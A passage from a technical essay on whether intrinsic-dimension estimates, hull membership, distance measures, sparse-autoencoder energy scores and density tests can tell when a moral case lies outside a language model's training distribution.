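*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) calls a space in which test images fall inside the hull "an imaginary feature space". It argues that test images lie outside the hull even in the features that trained models extract. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that this is true of the activations, but the quarter circle shows that a point can be outside the hull in the activations and inside it when measured along the surface. The autoencoder also makes the space concrete enough to test. The objection still has some force because, strictly speaking, only the autoencoder learned the bottleneck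 coordinates. The classifier's output layer adds up the 128 activations and never uses those coordinates.

Nearly everything falls inside the hull in 4 to 8 coordinates and outside the hull in pixel space, so neither hull separates familiar cases from new ones. The 16-coordinate hull does divide the test images, but it predicted errors less well than distance did.

### Estimating the dimension of a language model's representations

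The reply carries over to language models only if their activation vectors also need few coordinates. Most estimates of that number come from the distances between neighbouring points. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d. In high dimensions, therefore, a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be barely farther away than its nearest. The estimator known as TwoNN turns this into a formula:

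d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are a point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the average logarithm is 1, the data lie on a curve. If it is 0.05, which means that the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away, the estimate is 20 dimensions.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in six small models, with about 1,800 activation vectors per layer from Wikipedia text. A second estimator, which uses more neighbours, gave somewhat higher estimates. Both estimates rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell.

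| Model | Activations per vector | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, more neighbours | Last layer, more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

These models are old and tiny by current standards, but estimates for somewhat larger ones are similar. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of about 5 to 38 for open models with 768 to 4,096 activations per vector. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds estimates orders of magnitude below the number of activations, which is over 3,500 in every model it covers.

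If the estimate of about 20 dimensions is right, language models could well interpolate in Bonnasse-Gahot's sense. By the e^(d/2) rule for Gaussian data, enclosing most new points in 20 dimensions takes about 22,000 points. The real number is surely higher, but a trillion tokens of training text produce a trillion activation vectors at each layer. By the same rule, a trillion points stop being enough at around 55 dimensions, and at 100 nearly every new text falls outside. Whether the models interpolate therefore depends on whether the true dimension is nearer 20 or 100, and the estimators may not be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

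### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and similar estimators underestimate dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. An estimate of 20 is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a measurement.

Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the estimates cannot be tracking the true dimension from layer to layer. Nearly every operation in a neural network stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, has this property as long as its inputs are bounded. Such an operation can flatten a surface into a curve but not the reverse, so the true dimension can never increase from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of all three language models they examined. They attribute the rise to the vectors moving apart. Distances to near and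 far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratio shrinks towards 1, and the formula converts a ratio closer to 1 into a higher estimate. They suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the vectors vary across different directions.

The proof concerns dimension at infinitely small scales, which may not be the scale that matters here. A very thin ribbon has two dimensions but looks like a line from a distance. If a network stretches the ribbon's width a thousandfold, it looks like a surface, so an estimate of its dimension could rise even though its true dimension hasn't changed. That estimate could still be a fair guide to how many coordinates matter at working precision, but it would depend on the scale the analyst used.

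Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found such a dependence. In Qwen3-8B, texts that ended in a noun seemed to occupy more dimensions than texts that ended in a preposition. But the noun sample had more than 2,600 different final words and the preposition sample only about 43. When they limited both samples to 25 final words with 400 texts each, the order reversed. Texts with the same final word cluster together, so an estimator that uses few neighbours measures the variation within one word's cluster, while one that uses many measures the spread of the clusters. With N texts and k neighbours, the shift from the first to the second begins at N/k different final words, or about 78 for 10,000 texts and 128 neighbours.

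Two researchers could estimate different dimensions for the same moral cases if they format their prompts differently. If every description ends with the same question, such as "Is this permissible?", all the last-token vectors belong to one cluster. If the descriptions end in different words, the estimate may reflect vocabulary rather than the cases.

### Whether there is a surface at all

A low estimate doesn't establish that the data lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this for the embeddings that language models assign to single tokens. Around each token, they counted how many others lay within a given radius. On a smooth manifold, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius should give a straight line whose slope equals the dimension. They found statistically significant bends in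 all four models they tested: GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In three of the four, some slopes even increased with the radius, which also rules out a looser kind of smooth structure called a fibre bundle. Many of the tokens that failed the test were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word.

A moral case spans many tokens, and a network might smooth out these irregularities as it combines tokens into a text. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot reliably smooth them out. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then the space of token sequences cannot be a manifold at every length, because for any length at which it is one, there is a longer length at which it is not. They also give conditions under which the irregularities would reach the output of a typical transformer, the kind of network behind these models. If that happens, the answers to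 two prompts with the same meaning could differ in stability merely because one prompt contains an irregular token.

Mabrok accepts the result for raw embeddings but holds that the vectors from the first layer onwards do form a smooth manifold. As evidence, Mabrok reports that small patches of the data are almost flat at every layer. This is consistent with a smooth manifold, but 1,800 points are a sparse sample of a 20-dimensional surface and could easily miss irregularities. Applying Robinson and colleagues' test to these deeper vectors would be more convincing.

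Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked the vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it generated text. The vectors resembled random ones in the first layer, but in the last layer they had a low-dimensional structure that looked more like a fractal (a shape with detail at every scale) than a smooth surface. The estimated dimension depended on the distance measure used, so the researchers treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise count.

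"Between" is also harder to interpret for text than for images. Schulte and Rügamer point out that one image can change smoothly into another, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Because the possible texts can be listed one by one, their representations are a set of isolated points with a true dimension of zero. A smooth surface can still pass near these points and serve as a useful approximation, but much of the surface between two moral cases may correspond to no case that anyone could write down. Some moral considerations, such as a risk of death, come in degrees, but others, such as whether someone made a promise, mostly do not.

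The most direct test would be to repeat Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment on a language model. This would mean compressing the activation vectors of many training texts, putting the reconstructions back into the model, and checking whether its next-token probabilities stay about the same. This check is stricter than the original because the output is a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens instead of a choice among ten labels. Passing it could require far more than 20 coordinates.

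### How compression can hide a new consideration

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would leave a problem that is especially serious for moral cases. A compression keeps what was useful on the training data. If a case is new because of a consideration that never mattered there, the compression may drop that consideration, and the case will then look like a familiar one.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for classifiers. Suppose an input has two independent parts, one that determines its class in the training data and one that is the same kind of thing throughout, such as the features that mark an image as an X-ray. The theorem concerns a representation z that keeps everything needed to predict the label y and otherwise minimizes

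I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

Here I(x; z) is the amount of information z carries about the input x, I(z; y) is the amount it carries about the label y, and β sets the balance between them. Yang and colleagues show that such a representation contains no information about the constant part. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help tell one disease from another, so a fully compressed classifier discards that fact. A handwritten digit can then be mistaken for an ordinary X-ray. In one of their examples, a detector based on a model trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the images that really were familiar.

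A network can map unfamiliar inputs on top of familiar ones, a problem that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls "feature collapse". The two then have the same coordinates, so any hull that contains one also contains the other. No calculation on the compressed representation can tell them apart.

Language models are less exposed to this problem than the theorem might suggest, because real networks compress only partly and pretraining covers a wide range of subjects. Breadth also helped in the image experiments, where a detector using features from a broadly pretrained network let through only 0.9% of images from outside the domain. Fine-tuning on a single domain brought much of the problem back, with 38.9% getting through in one such model. For moral cases, a consideration is therefore most likely to be lost in fine-tuning on a narrow set of judgments or in the analyst's own autoencoder.

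The sperm donation case shows what the loss would look like. Two numbers can describe each way of conceiving a child, one for whether a close relative takes part and one for whether it involves sex.

| Way of conceiving | A close relative takes part | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| With a stranger's donated sperm | 0 | 0 |
| By an ordinary couple | 0 | 1 |
| By incest | 1 | 1 |
| With sperm from the husband's father | 1 | 0 |

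If the training data contain only the first three rows, the father's donation is outside their hull, because in every weighted average of those rows the first number is no larger than the second. Now compress the table to one coordinate. If the first column survives, the donation lands exactly on incest. If the second survives, it lands on ordinary donation from a stranger. Either way it is inside the hull, and the two compressions suggest opposite verdicts. (If the training data do contain the fourth row, the case is inside for a good reason.)

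With the copied minds, compression can merge two considerations that have always gone together. When someone consents to something, the person affected is usually that same person, with the same past. Otherwise it is someone else, with a separate past. If the first coordinate is 1 for "same person" and the second is 1 for "same past", the familiar cases are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The other copy is a different person with the same past up to the copying, which is roughly (0, 1). An autoencoder with one straight coordinate would keep the line through the two familiar points and move the new case to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5). That point is inside the hull, halfway between consenting for oneself and consenting for a stranger. But it describes someone who is half the same person and shares half her past, whereas the copy is a different person who shares all of her past up to the copying.

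The geometry is the same as on the quarter circle, where a point off the straight segment also lay between its ends when measured by angle. The angle fully specified the input there, so ignoring the distance from the segment lost no information, but the case of the copied minds is hard because of its distance from the line.

The accuracy check would miss both mistakes because it averages over test inputs from the same source as the training data. In ordinary cases about consent, the two considerations always lead to the same answer, so an autoencoder could lose the difference between them without changing any answer on the test set.

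Choosing moral coordinates in advance, such as one for each broad moral concern, might avoid this problem but could lose much of what a model represents about a case. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of six concerns on the activations of small OLMo models to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, and took the direction along which it separated them. The same procedure gave a direction for each kind of dilemma between two concerns, such as the conflict between care and authority when a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of agony. The plane through the two relevant concerns' directions explained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as the plane through a mismatched pair, but most of the dilemma's direction still lay outside the relevant plane. Some of this remainder is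 probably noise, since there were only 20 dilemmas of each kind and each direction has 2,048 coordinates. But if much of it is real, describing the nurse's case by its care and authority values alone would lose most of what the model represents about the conflict.

Keeping everything doesn't solve the problem either, because a good novelty measure has to ignore some things. It should ignore that the lie about the surprise party takes place on Mars, but not that the two copies share a past. Ordinary training cases contain neither Mars bases nor copied minds, so reconstruction error on those cases can't show which of these details is safe to drop, and someone has to decide that on moral grounds.

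An experimenter could at least check whether a particular consideration has survived by changing only that detail of the donation case. The donor could become a stranger, or a twin sister who grew up elsewhere could replace the consenting copy. If the model's activations change but the bottleneck coordinates barely do, the autoencoder has dropped the consideration. If neither changes, the model didn't represent it at that layer. This check doesn't depend on the model's verdict, but it works only for considerations that somebody has thought to vary.

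## Distance from the training examples in representation space

Distance measures how far a point is from the training examples, while hull membership only shows whether the point is inside the hull. Distance can also identify points inside the hull that have no training example nearby.

François Chollet described the idea behind this approach in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of the Keras software library. He argued that deep networks are capable only of "local generalization" close to their training data, while people are also capable of "extreme generalization", which means using little or no new data to adapt to situations they have never met. A network that learned to land a rocket on the Moon by trial and error would need thousands or even millions of launches, he wrote, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

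Chollet wrote in the post that deep learning could not turn a product description into working code, however much data a model had, but language models now do this routinely. Networks may generalize farther than he thought, or web-scale training data may leave few requests far from an example. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to measure how far a request is from the training examples.

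### Two measures that can disagree

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The analyst runs the training examples through the network and stores their activation vectors in a bank, then runs a new input through the same network and computes how far its vector is from the bank. If the distance exceeds some threshold, the input counts as outside the training distribution.

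The simplest choice is the distance to the nearest neighbour,

d(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖,

where f(x) is the activation vector of the new input, the xᵢ are the training examples, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. A common variant uses the tenth or fiftieth nearest neighbour, so that one stray training example cannot make a remote region look familiar.

Mahalanobis distance instead compares the new vector with the training data as a whole:

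D(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

Here μ is the mean of the training vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's gap from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation, then combines the results by Pythagoras' theorem. A gap therefore counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* with a point at the same ordinary distance from two training sets, one tightly packed and one spread out. Its Mahalanobis distance from the tightly packed set is more than three times that from the spread-out set.

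Suppose a training set has four examples, at (−4, −1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their standard deviations are 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second.

| New point | Inside the hull? | Distance to nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 4.1 | 0 |
| (6, 1) | No | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| (4, 3) | No | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The point (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so by that measure it is as familiar as possible. But the data form two clumps with nothing between them, and (0, 0) lies in the gap, farther from its nearest neighbour than the other two points are from theirs. Those two points are equally far from their nearest neighbours, but (4, 3) lies away from the data in the direction in which the data vary least.

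When training examples form clusters, image researchers usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the new example's distance to the nearest mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains this method. Moral cases have no agreed list of classes, so an analyst would have to choose one. Otherwise both measures are easy to apply to moral cases, and neither uses the model's verdict on the new case.

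### Distance as a predictor of errors

Bonnasse-Gahot tested whether distance predicts errors better than hull membership does, using the 16-coordinate bottleneck in which about half of the test images fell inside the hull. The test was a logistic regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × distance + c × inside + e × distance × inside,

where p is the chance that the network classifies an image correctly, and "inside" is 1 for images in the hull and 0 for the rest. The regression is needed because images inside the hull also tend to be closer to the training images. Hull membership could therefore seem to predict success only because it goes along with closeness.

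Distance from the training set was the main factor, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. Being inside the hull also helped for the fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, but this effect was not consistent across the other networks, image collections and distance measures. Correctly classified images were closer to the training set than misclassified ones, both inside and outside the hull. In the original activations, this difference was larger for the more accurate networks, so their higher accuracy did not come from relying less on closeness to the training examples.

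Fully connected networks trained on small colour photographs were the one exception to the pattern, and only with some distance measures, though they classified poorly anyway. One of the measures took the distance to the nearest training image *of the correct class*, so no one could use it on a new moral case without first knowing the right verdict.

These test images all came from the same source as the training images, and the networks were small. The result is still the best reason to prefer distance to the hull, because it compares the two measures on the same errors.

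### Which vector stands for a whole case

Measuring the distance between cases requires a single vector for each case. Yu and colleagues used the vector at the last token. The other usual option is to average the vectors over all the tokens. Either can be taken from any layer.

Averaging the token vectors gives every token equal weight, so a 10-token clause contributes only a twentieth of the average for a 200-token case, even if the whole verdict depends on it. Later tokens can carry some of the clause's content, so its influence may be greater. Using the last token's vector avoids this equal weighting, but that vector also reflects what the model is about to write. Osman and colleagues found that texts ending in the same word cluster together.

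The choice can change which case is nearest. In the invented example below, the first coordinate stands for how much a text concerns Mars and the second for how dangerous the lie is.

| Text | Average over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| A lie about a surprise party on Mars | (0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| A lie about a surprise party on Earth | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A lie about the air supply on Mars | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |

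When the representation is averaged over all tokens, the Mars party case is 0.1 from the lie about the air supply and 0.4 from the Earth party case. When the representation is taken from the last token, the Mars party case is 0.9 from the lie about the air supply and 0.1 from the Earth party case. The choice of method therefore determines whether the nearer example is a dangerous lie or a harmless one, even for the same model and text.

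*At the Edge of Understanding* recommends choosing a layer by testing on held-out data, and reports that middle-to-late layers tend to have the most informative features. It also tests how closely the layers of a small model agree when each is used to separate clean stories from stories with 80% of their words misspelled. Agreement between pairs of layers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.87 to 0.98.

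This agreement is only weak reassurance because the task was easy. Layer 6 sorted 98.8% of the texts correctly. If two layers are both that accurate, their classifications must match on at least 97.6% of the texts, which gives a kappa of about 0.95. Two layers could match this closely on heavily misspelled text and still differ on which ordinary-looking moral case is more unusual.

### Similar in what respects

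Choosing a layer or an averaging method is partly choosing which similarities count. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970) that such choices are unavoidable.

Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, and shows that any two things then share equally many properties, so counting shared properties cannot measure similarity. Suppose the tram, the lie on Mars, the sperm donation and the copied minds are the only things that exist. The tram and the lie both belong to four classes: the class of just those two, the class of those two and the donation, the class of those two and the copied minds, and the class of all four. Every other pair also shares four classes. With n things, any two share 2^(n−2) classes.

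Which properties are important depends on who is comparing the items and why, so counting only the important ones does not settle how similar two items are. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going, so each may pick a different pair of bags as the most alike.

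Goodman's argument is compatible with precise similarity scores once someone has fixed the respects and their weights. A representation space fixes both through its coordinates and their scales, but these come from training to predict text. A detail can matter a great deal for predicting the next word without mattering morally. The word "Mars" affects which words are likely to follow it, but has little bearing on whether a party guest may lie. Mahalanobis distance reweights the directions by how much the training data vary along them, which is not a moral standard either.

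Goodman also doubts that similarity can justify predictions. Any new point on a graph is like the earlier points in that some curve passes through them all, so "the future will be like the past" doesn't rule out any prediction. Goodman suggests that our practice of making predictions may set the standards of similarity, rather than the reverse. Neural networks fit this description well, because training brings two kinds of text together in representation space when treating them alike improves predictions. If a model then judges a new case as it judges the case's nearest neighbours, their closeness helps explain the verdict but gives little independent reason to trust it. A model that wrongly treats every family donation as incest might well place family donation and incest close together.

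### An energy score built from sparse features

A measure of distance need not compare a case with stored examples at all. *At the Edge of Understanding* instead asks how hard it is to describe an activation vector in terms that work well for familiar text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features chosen from a large stock:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), and the reconstruction is Dz.

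The list z gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. W, b and D are learned. Unlike Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder, a sparse one has far more features than there are activations, but it uses only a small share of them at a time. The one for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, has 65,536 features for 4,096 activations. Training minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (the sum of the strengths in z),

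so the reconstruction has to be accurate while most strengths stay at zero. The constant λ sets the balance.

The energy score of an activation vector then has two terms:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ].

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, weighted by rarity, where pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, one active on half of them has a weight of 0, and more common features have negative weights. For example, consider two vectors that each have one active feature, with strength 1. The first has twice the median error and a feature active on 1% of training examples, so it scores 2 + 4.6 = 6.6. The second has the median error and a feature active on 10%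 of them, so it scores 1 + 2.2 = 3.2.

The experimenters tested the energy score on their toy model of children's stories, a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, or changing capitals. When every word had a typo, the model's activations used nearly 30% more features than on the clean text. The average energy score also rose.

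| Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Children's stories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Children's stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The energy score detected subtle shifts somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance. When 20% of words had typos, a randomly chosen misspelled text had a higher energy score than a randomly chosen clean one 82% of the time, compared with 76% for Mahalanobis distance. When 80% of words had typos, both figures were above 98%.

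However, the two measures gave different results for individual texts. The correlation between them was near zero (−0.07) among texts with 20% typos and 0.66 among texts with 80% typos. So two reasonable measures can both detect a mild shift on average and still rank the texts in unrelated orders. Most moral cases in plain English are probably mild shifts in this sense, so which of them counts as the most novel could depend largely on the measure.

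Typos also made models less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos. Llama's activations used more features as the share of typos grew. For feature count to measure novelty, a higher count would have to predict more errors among questions with the same share of typos. These results don't show that, because they only compare questions with different shares of typos.

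The score also depends on wording. A misspelled account of the Porto tram would probably score higher than a clean one, even though the moral details are the same. Shakespeare scores higher than half-misspelled stories, but many of his plots involve familiar betrayals and broken promises. Averaging the score over many rewordings of a case would reduce this effect, but it would not remove the effect of an unfamiliar setting, because every faithful rewording of the surprise party on Mars has to mention Mars.

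### Looking unusual and coming from elsewhere

Li and colleagues object to all methods that use a classifier's features to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, when the question is whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong.

Distance-based detection can fail when the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as in feature collapse. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. It ranked a random dog as farther from the training data than a random familiar image about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To see how much of the problem lay in the features, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and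 unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder image collections. A more flexible classifier might have done better, so the remaining error is not a limit on every possible method.

The other problem is irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful combinations of features, Mahalanobis distance improved at detecting them by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But combinations chosen to detect one collection of unfamiliar images made it worse at detecting others. Consistent with Goodman's point, no single set of combinations was best for every kind of novelty, so choosing the right ones required knowing in advance what kind to look for.

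Liu and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour detectors work well on images from a visibly different domain, such as close-ups of textures, but less well on images that resemble the training data without belonging to any of its classes. They attribute part of this weakness to outliers among the stored training examples, which can lie closer to these unfamiliar images than to typical images from the training classes. Capping the outliers' extreme coordinates improved detection, but it can't help where the features don't distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

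Li and colleagues say the right question is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. For moral cases, that is not quite the question that matters, because a new dilemma can come from a familiar source and an old one from an unfamiliar source. But a measure of moral novelty can still fail in the same two ways: its features may not register the new consideration, or it may give those features too little weight.

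### What networks do far from their data

Knowing that a case is far from the training examples would be more useful if one also knew how the model tends to behave there. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives one example, using networks trained to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Many networks are built from ReLU units, so their output is a chain of straight pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the training data. If its slope near x = 3 is about 6, the network's output beyond that point is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. Networks built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, behaved similarly. At x = 200, one returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. When the true pattern is made of straight pieces and the training data include every bend, continuing the last piece gives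 the right answer at any distance.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that other networks' outputs often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant is the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training set. They saw the pattern across a range of image collections and one collection of product reviews, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constant terms in those layers dominate the output.

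Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results. Runaway trends occur in networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalization. Retreat to a constant is more likely in networks with many inputs, normalized activations and outputs that are probabilities. Language models have all three features, so retreat to a constant is the better guess for them. Rocha and colleagues also consider this retreat more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

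If 70% of the verdicts in a classifier's training set were "wrong", then on a sufficiently remote case it would answer "wrong" with a probability of about 70%, regardless of the details of the case. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent may be a stock answer, such as advice to weigh everyone's interests. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct verdicts. If models fall back on default answers, their verdicts should vary less from case to case as the cases get farther from the training examples. But Kang and colleagues produced some of their largest shifts from the training data by rotating images or adding noise, and a clearly written dilemma may never be that far from the training examples.

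### Distance and difficulty in the four cases

The exact scores of the four cases would depend on the model, the layer and the training data, but their rough positions are easy to guess. The Porto tram case should be close to many discussions of the trolley problem. The Mars party case should be farther away, because few texts combine a space base, a cancelled dinner and a well-meant lie. The sperm donation case uses ordinary words about families and fertility clinics, so it should be fairly close to a lot of text, including text about incest. The copied minds case should be close to science fiction and farther from consent guidance that real clinics or courts have used.

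Ranking cases by distance therefore puts the Mars case and the donation in the wrong order. A reviewer who checked only the most distant cases would examine a harmless lie and miss the donation. Closeness doesn't guarantee much either, since training texts with similar embeddings but no shared content appear not to improve performance.

Rocha and colleagues produced the same reversal in a setting with known answers. They trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²) at points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested them between 2.2 and 4 units. Because the sine repeats every 2π, the training data determine some distant answers for anyone who has found the rule. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is within the range of sums seen in training (1 to 4.84). The data don't determine the answer at 2.5, even though that point is closer to the training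 examples, because the sum there is 6.25 and no multiple of 2π brings it into that range.

Together, the data and the repeating pattern determined the answers for 56.3% of the distant test points. These points were on average farther from the training data than the undetermined ones (1.16 units versus 0.82), so a detector based on distance would have assigned more doubt to the points whose answers were known. A search over formulas found the rule and predicted the determined points to within rounding error, while the neural networks did badly on both groups.

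The lie on Mars is like one of the settled points. Anyone who understands why a small deception is acceptable for a surprise party can apply the same reason on Mars. Distance would still be a good reason to doubt a model that had only learned to associate such lies with living rooms and birthday cakes. So what the distance implies about a model depends on whether it has learned the rule.

### Whether a better representation would help

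An obvious remedy is a space in which moral similarity determines distance, so that the party on Mars lies near the party on Earth and the donation lies far from incest. Such a space would guarantee reliable verdicts if any two cases within some distance r of each other always deserved the same verdict, because anyone could then judge a new case by copying the verdict on a familiar case within r. Building a space with this guarantee, or checking that the guarantee held, would require already knowing the right verdicts for the new cases.

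A simpler space could record which considerations are present but not how much each one matters. People who disagree about a verdict can often agree on that list. The list is enough for the two easier cases, because the party on Mars involves the same relevant considerations as the party on Earth, and the Porto tram involves the same ones as the standard trolley problem. The distance in each pair is therefore zero, whatever weights we give the considerations.

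The nearest precedent for the donation depends on how kinship and sex are weighted. In the earlier table of ways to conceive a child, the donation is at (1, 0) for kinship and sex, exactly 1 away from both incest at (1, 1) and donation by a stranger at (0, 0). Halving the weight on sex makes incest the nearest precedent, while halving the weight on kinship makes it donation by a stranger. An analyst who chooses weights that break the tie therefore also takes a side in the moral argument. The copied minds produce the same kind of tie, since the other copy's consent is equally far from consenting for oneself and from consenting for a stranger.

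A tie between precedents may be more useful than the distance to them. An analyst could find a case's nearest precedents under a range of reasonable weights and check whether their accepted verdicts conflict. This test would flag the donation and the copied minds but not the party on Mars, and it wouldn't use the model's verdict on any of them. It would still depend on someone having listed the right considerations. If the list omits whether two people share a past, the other copy counts as a stranger and the conflict disappears.

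## Probability under the training distribution

We can ask how often the process that generated the training examples would produce a case, instead of measuring the case's distance from particular examples. Under this approach, a case counts as outside the distribution if the process would never or very rarely produce it.

### Never and rarely

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of things it can produce. In the earlier example of points dropped on the rim of a circle, the support is the rim, so the centre has probability zero. A short arc of the rim might have a probability of one in a million, so a point there is rare but possible.

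Some researchers use "support" to mean the training sample instead of the process that generated it. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a language model's training support as the set of token sequences in its training data. They note that those exact sequences almost never recur in practice. By that definition, nearly every moral case is outside the support, as it was under the token-by-token hull test.

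If "support" refers to the process that generates the documents, it is hard to show that any moral case lies outside it. Suppose a billion documents, drawn independently, contain no instance of a case. At the 95% confidence level, the probability that a document contains the case could still be as high as about 3 in a billion, so the next ten billion documents might contain about 30 instances. A language model's own estimate can't show whether a case lies outside the support, because the model's final step gives every token, and therefore every string, a probability above zero.

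Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are sceptical of zero probabilities even for images. Even when two image collections seem to have nothing in common, the slightest Gaussian noise in either gives every possible image some density. Web text has a similar kind of noise, since some novelists and philosophers invent situations precisely because nobody has described them before. Hardly anyone can therefore defend the claim that the process behind the training text could never have produced a particular case, which leaves low probability as the usable test.

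### Density depends on the coordinates

When data vary continuously, any exact point usually has probability zero, so analysts use density, which is probability per unit of length or volume. Density depends on how one records the data, which is a problem for tests that call a point an outlier if its density is below some threshold.

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. The density of the side length is 1 everywhere in that range. If the factory records some other quantity z = f(x) instead of the side x, where f is smooth and always increasing or always decreasing, the density becomes

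p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

The slope f′(x) measures how much the new scale stretches the old one near x. Stretching spreads the tiles out and lowers the density. For the area, f(x) = x² and the slope is 2x, which is 0.2 for a tile with a side of 0.1 and 1.8 for a tile with a side of 0.9.

| Side of tile | Density by side | Density by area | Density by square root of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |
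| 0.9 m | 1 | 0.56 | 1.9 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the large tile is an outlier by area, the small tile is an outlier by the square root of its side length, and neither is an outlier by side length. The tiles are the same in all three cases, and each measurement can be calculated from either of the others.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any distribution with positive density throughout a convex region, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible change of coordinates can make every point's density equal its score. The construction stretches a single coordinate, by a factor of two where the current density is twice the desired one. Even if the overall distribution must stay exactly the same, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can still swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier.

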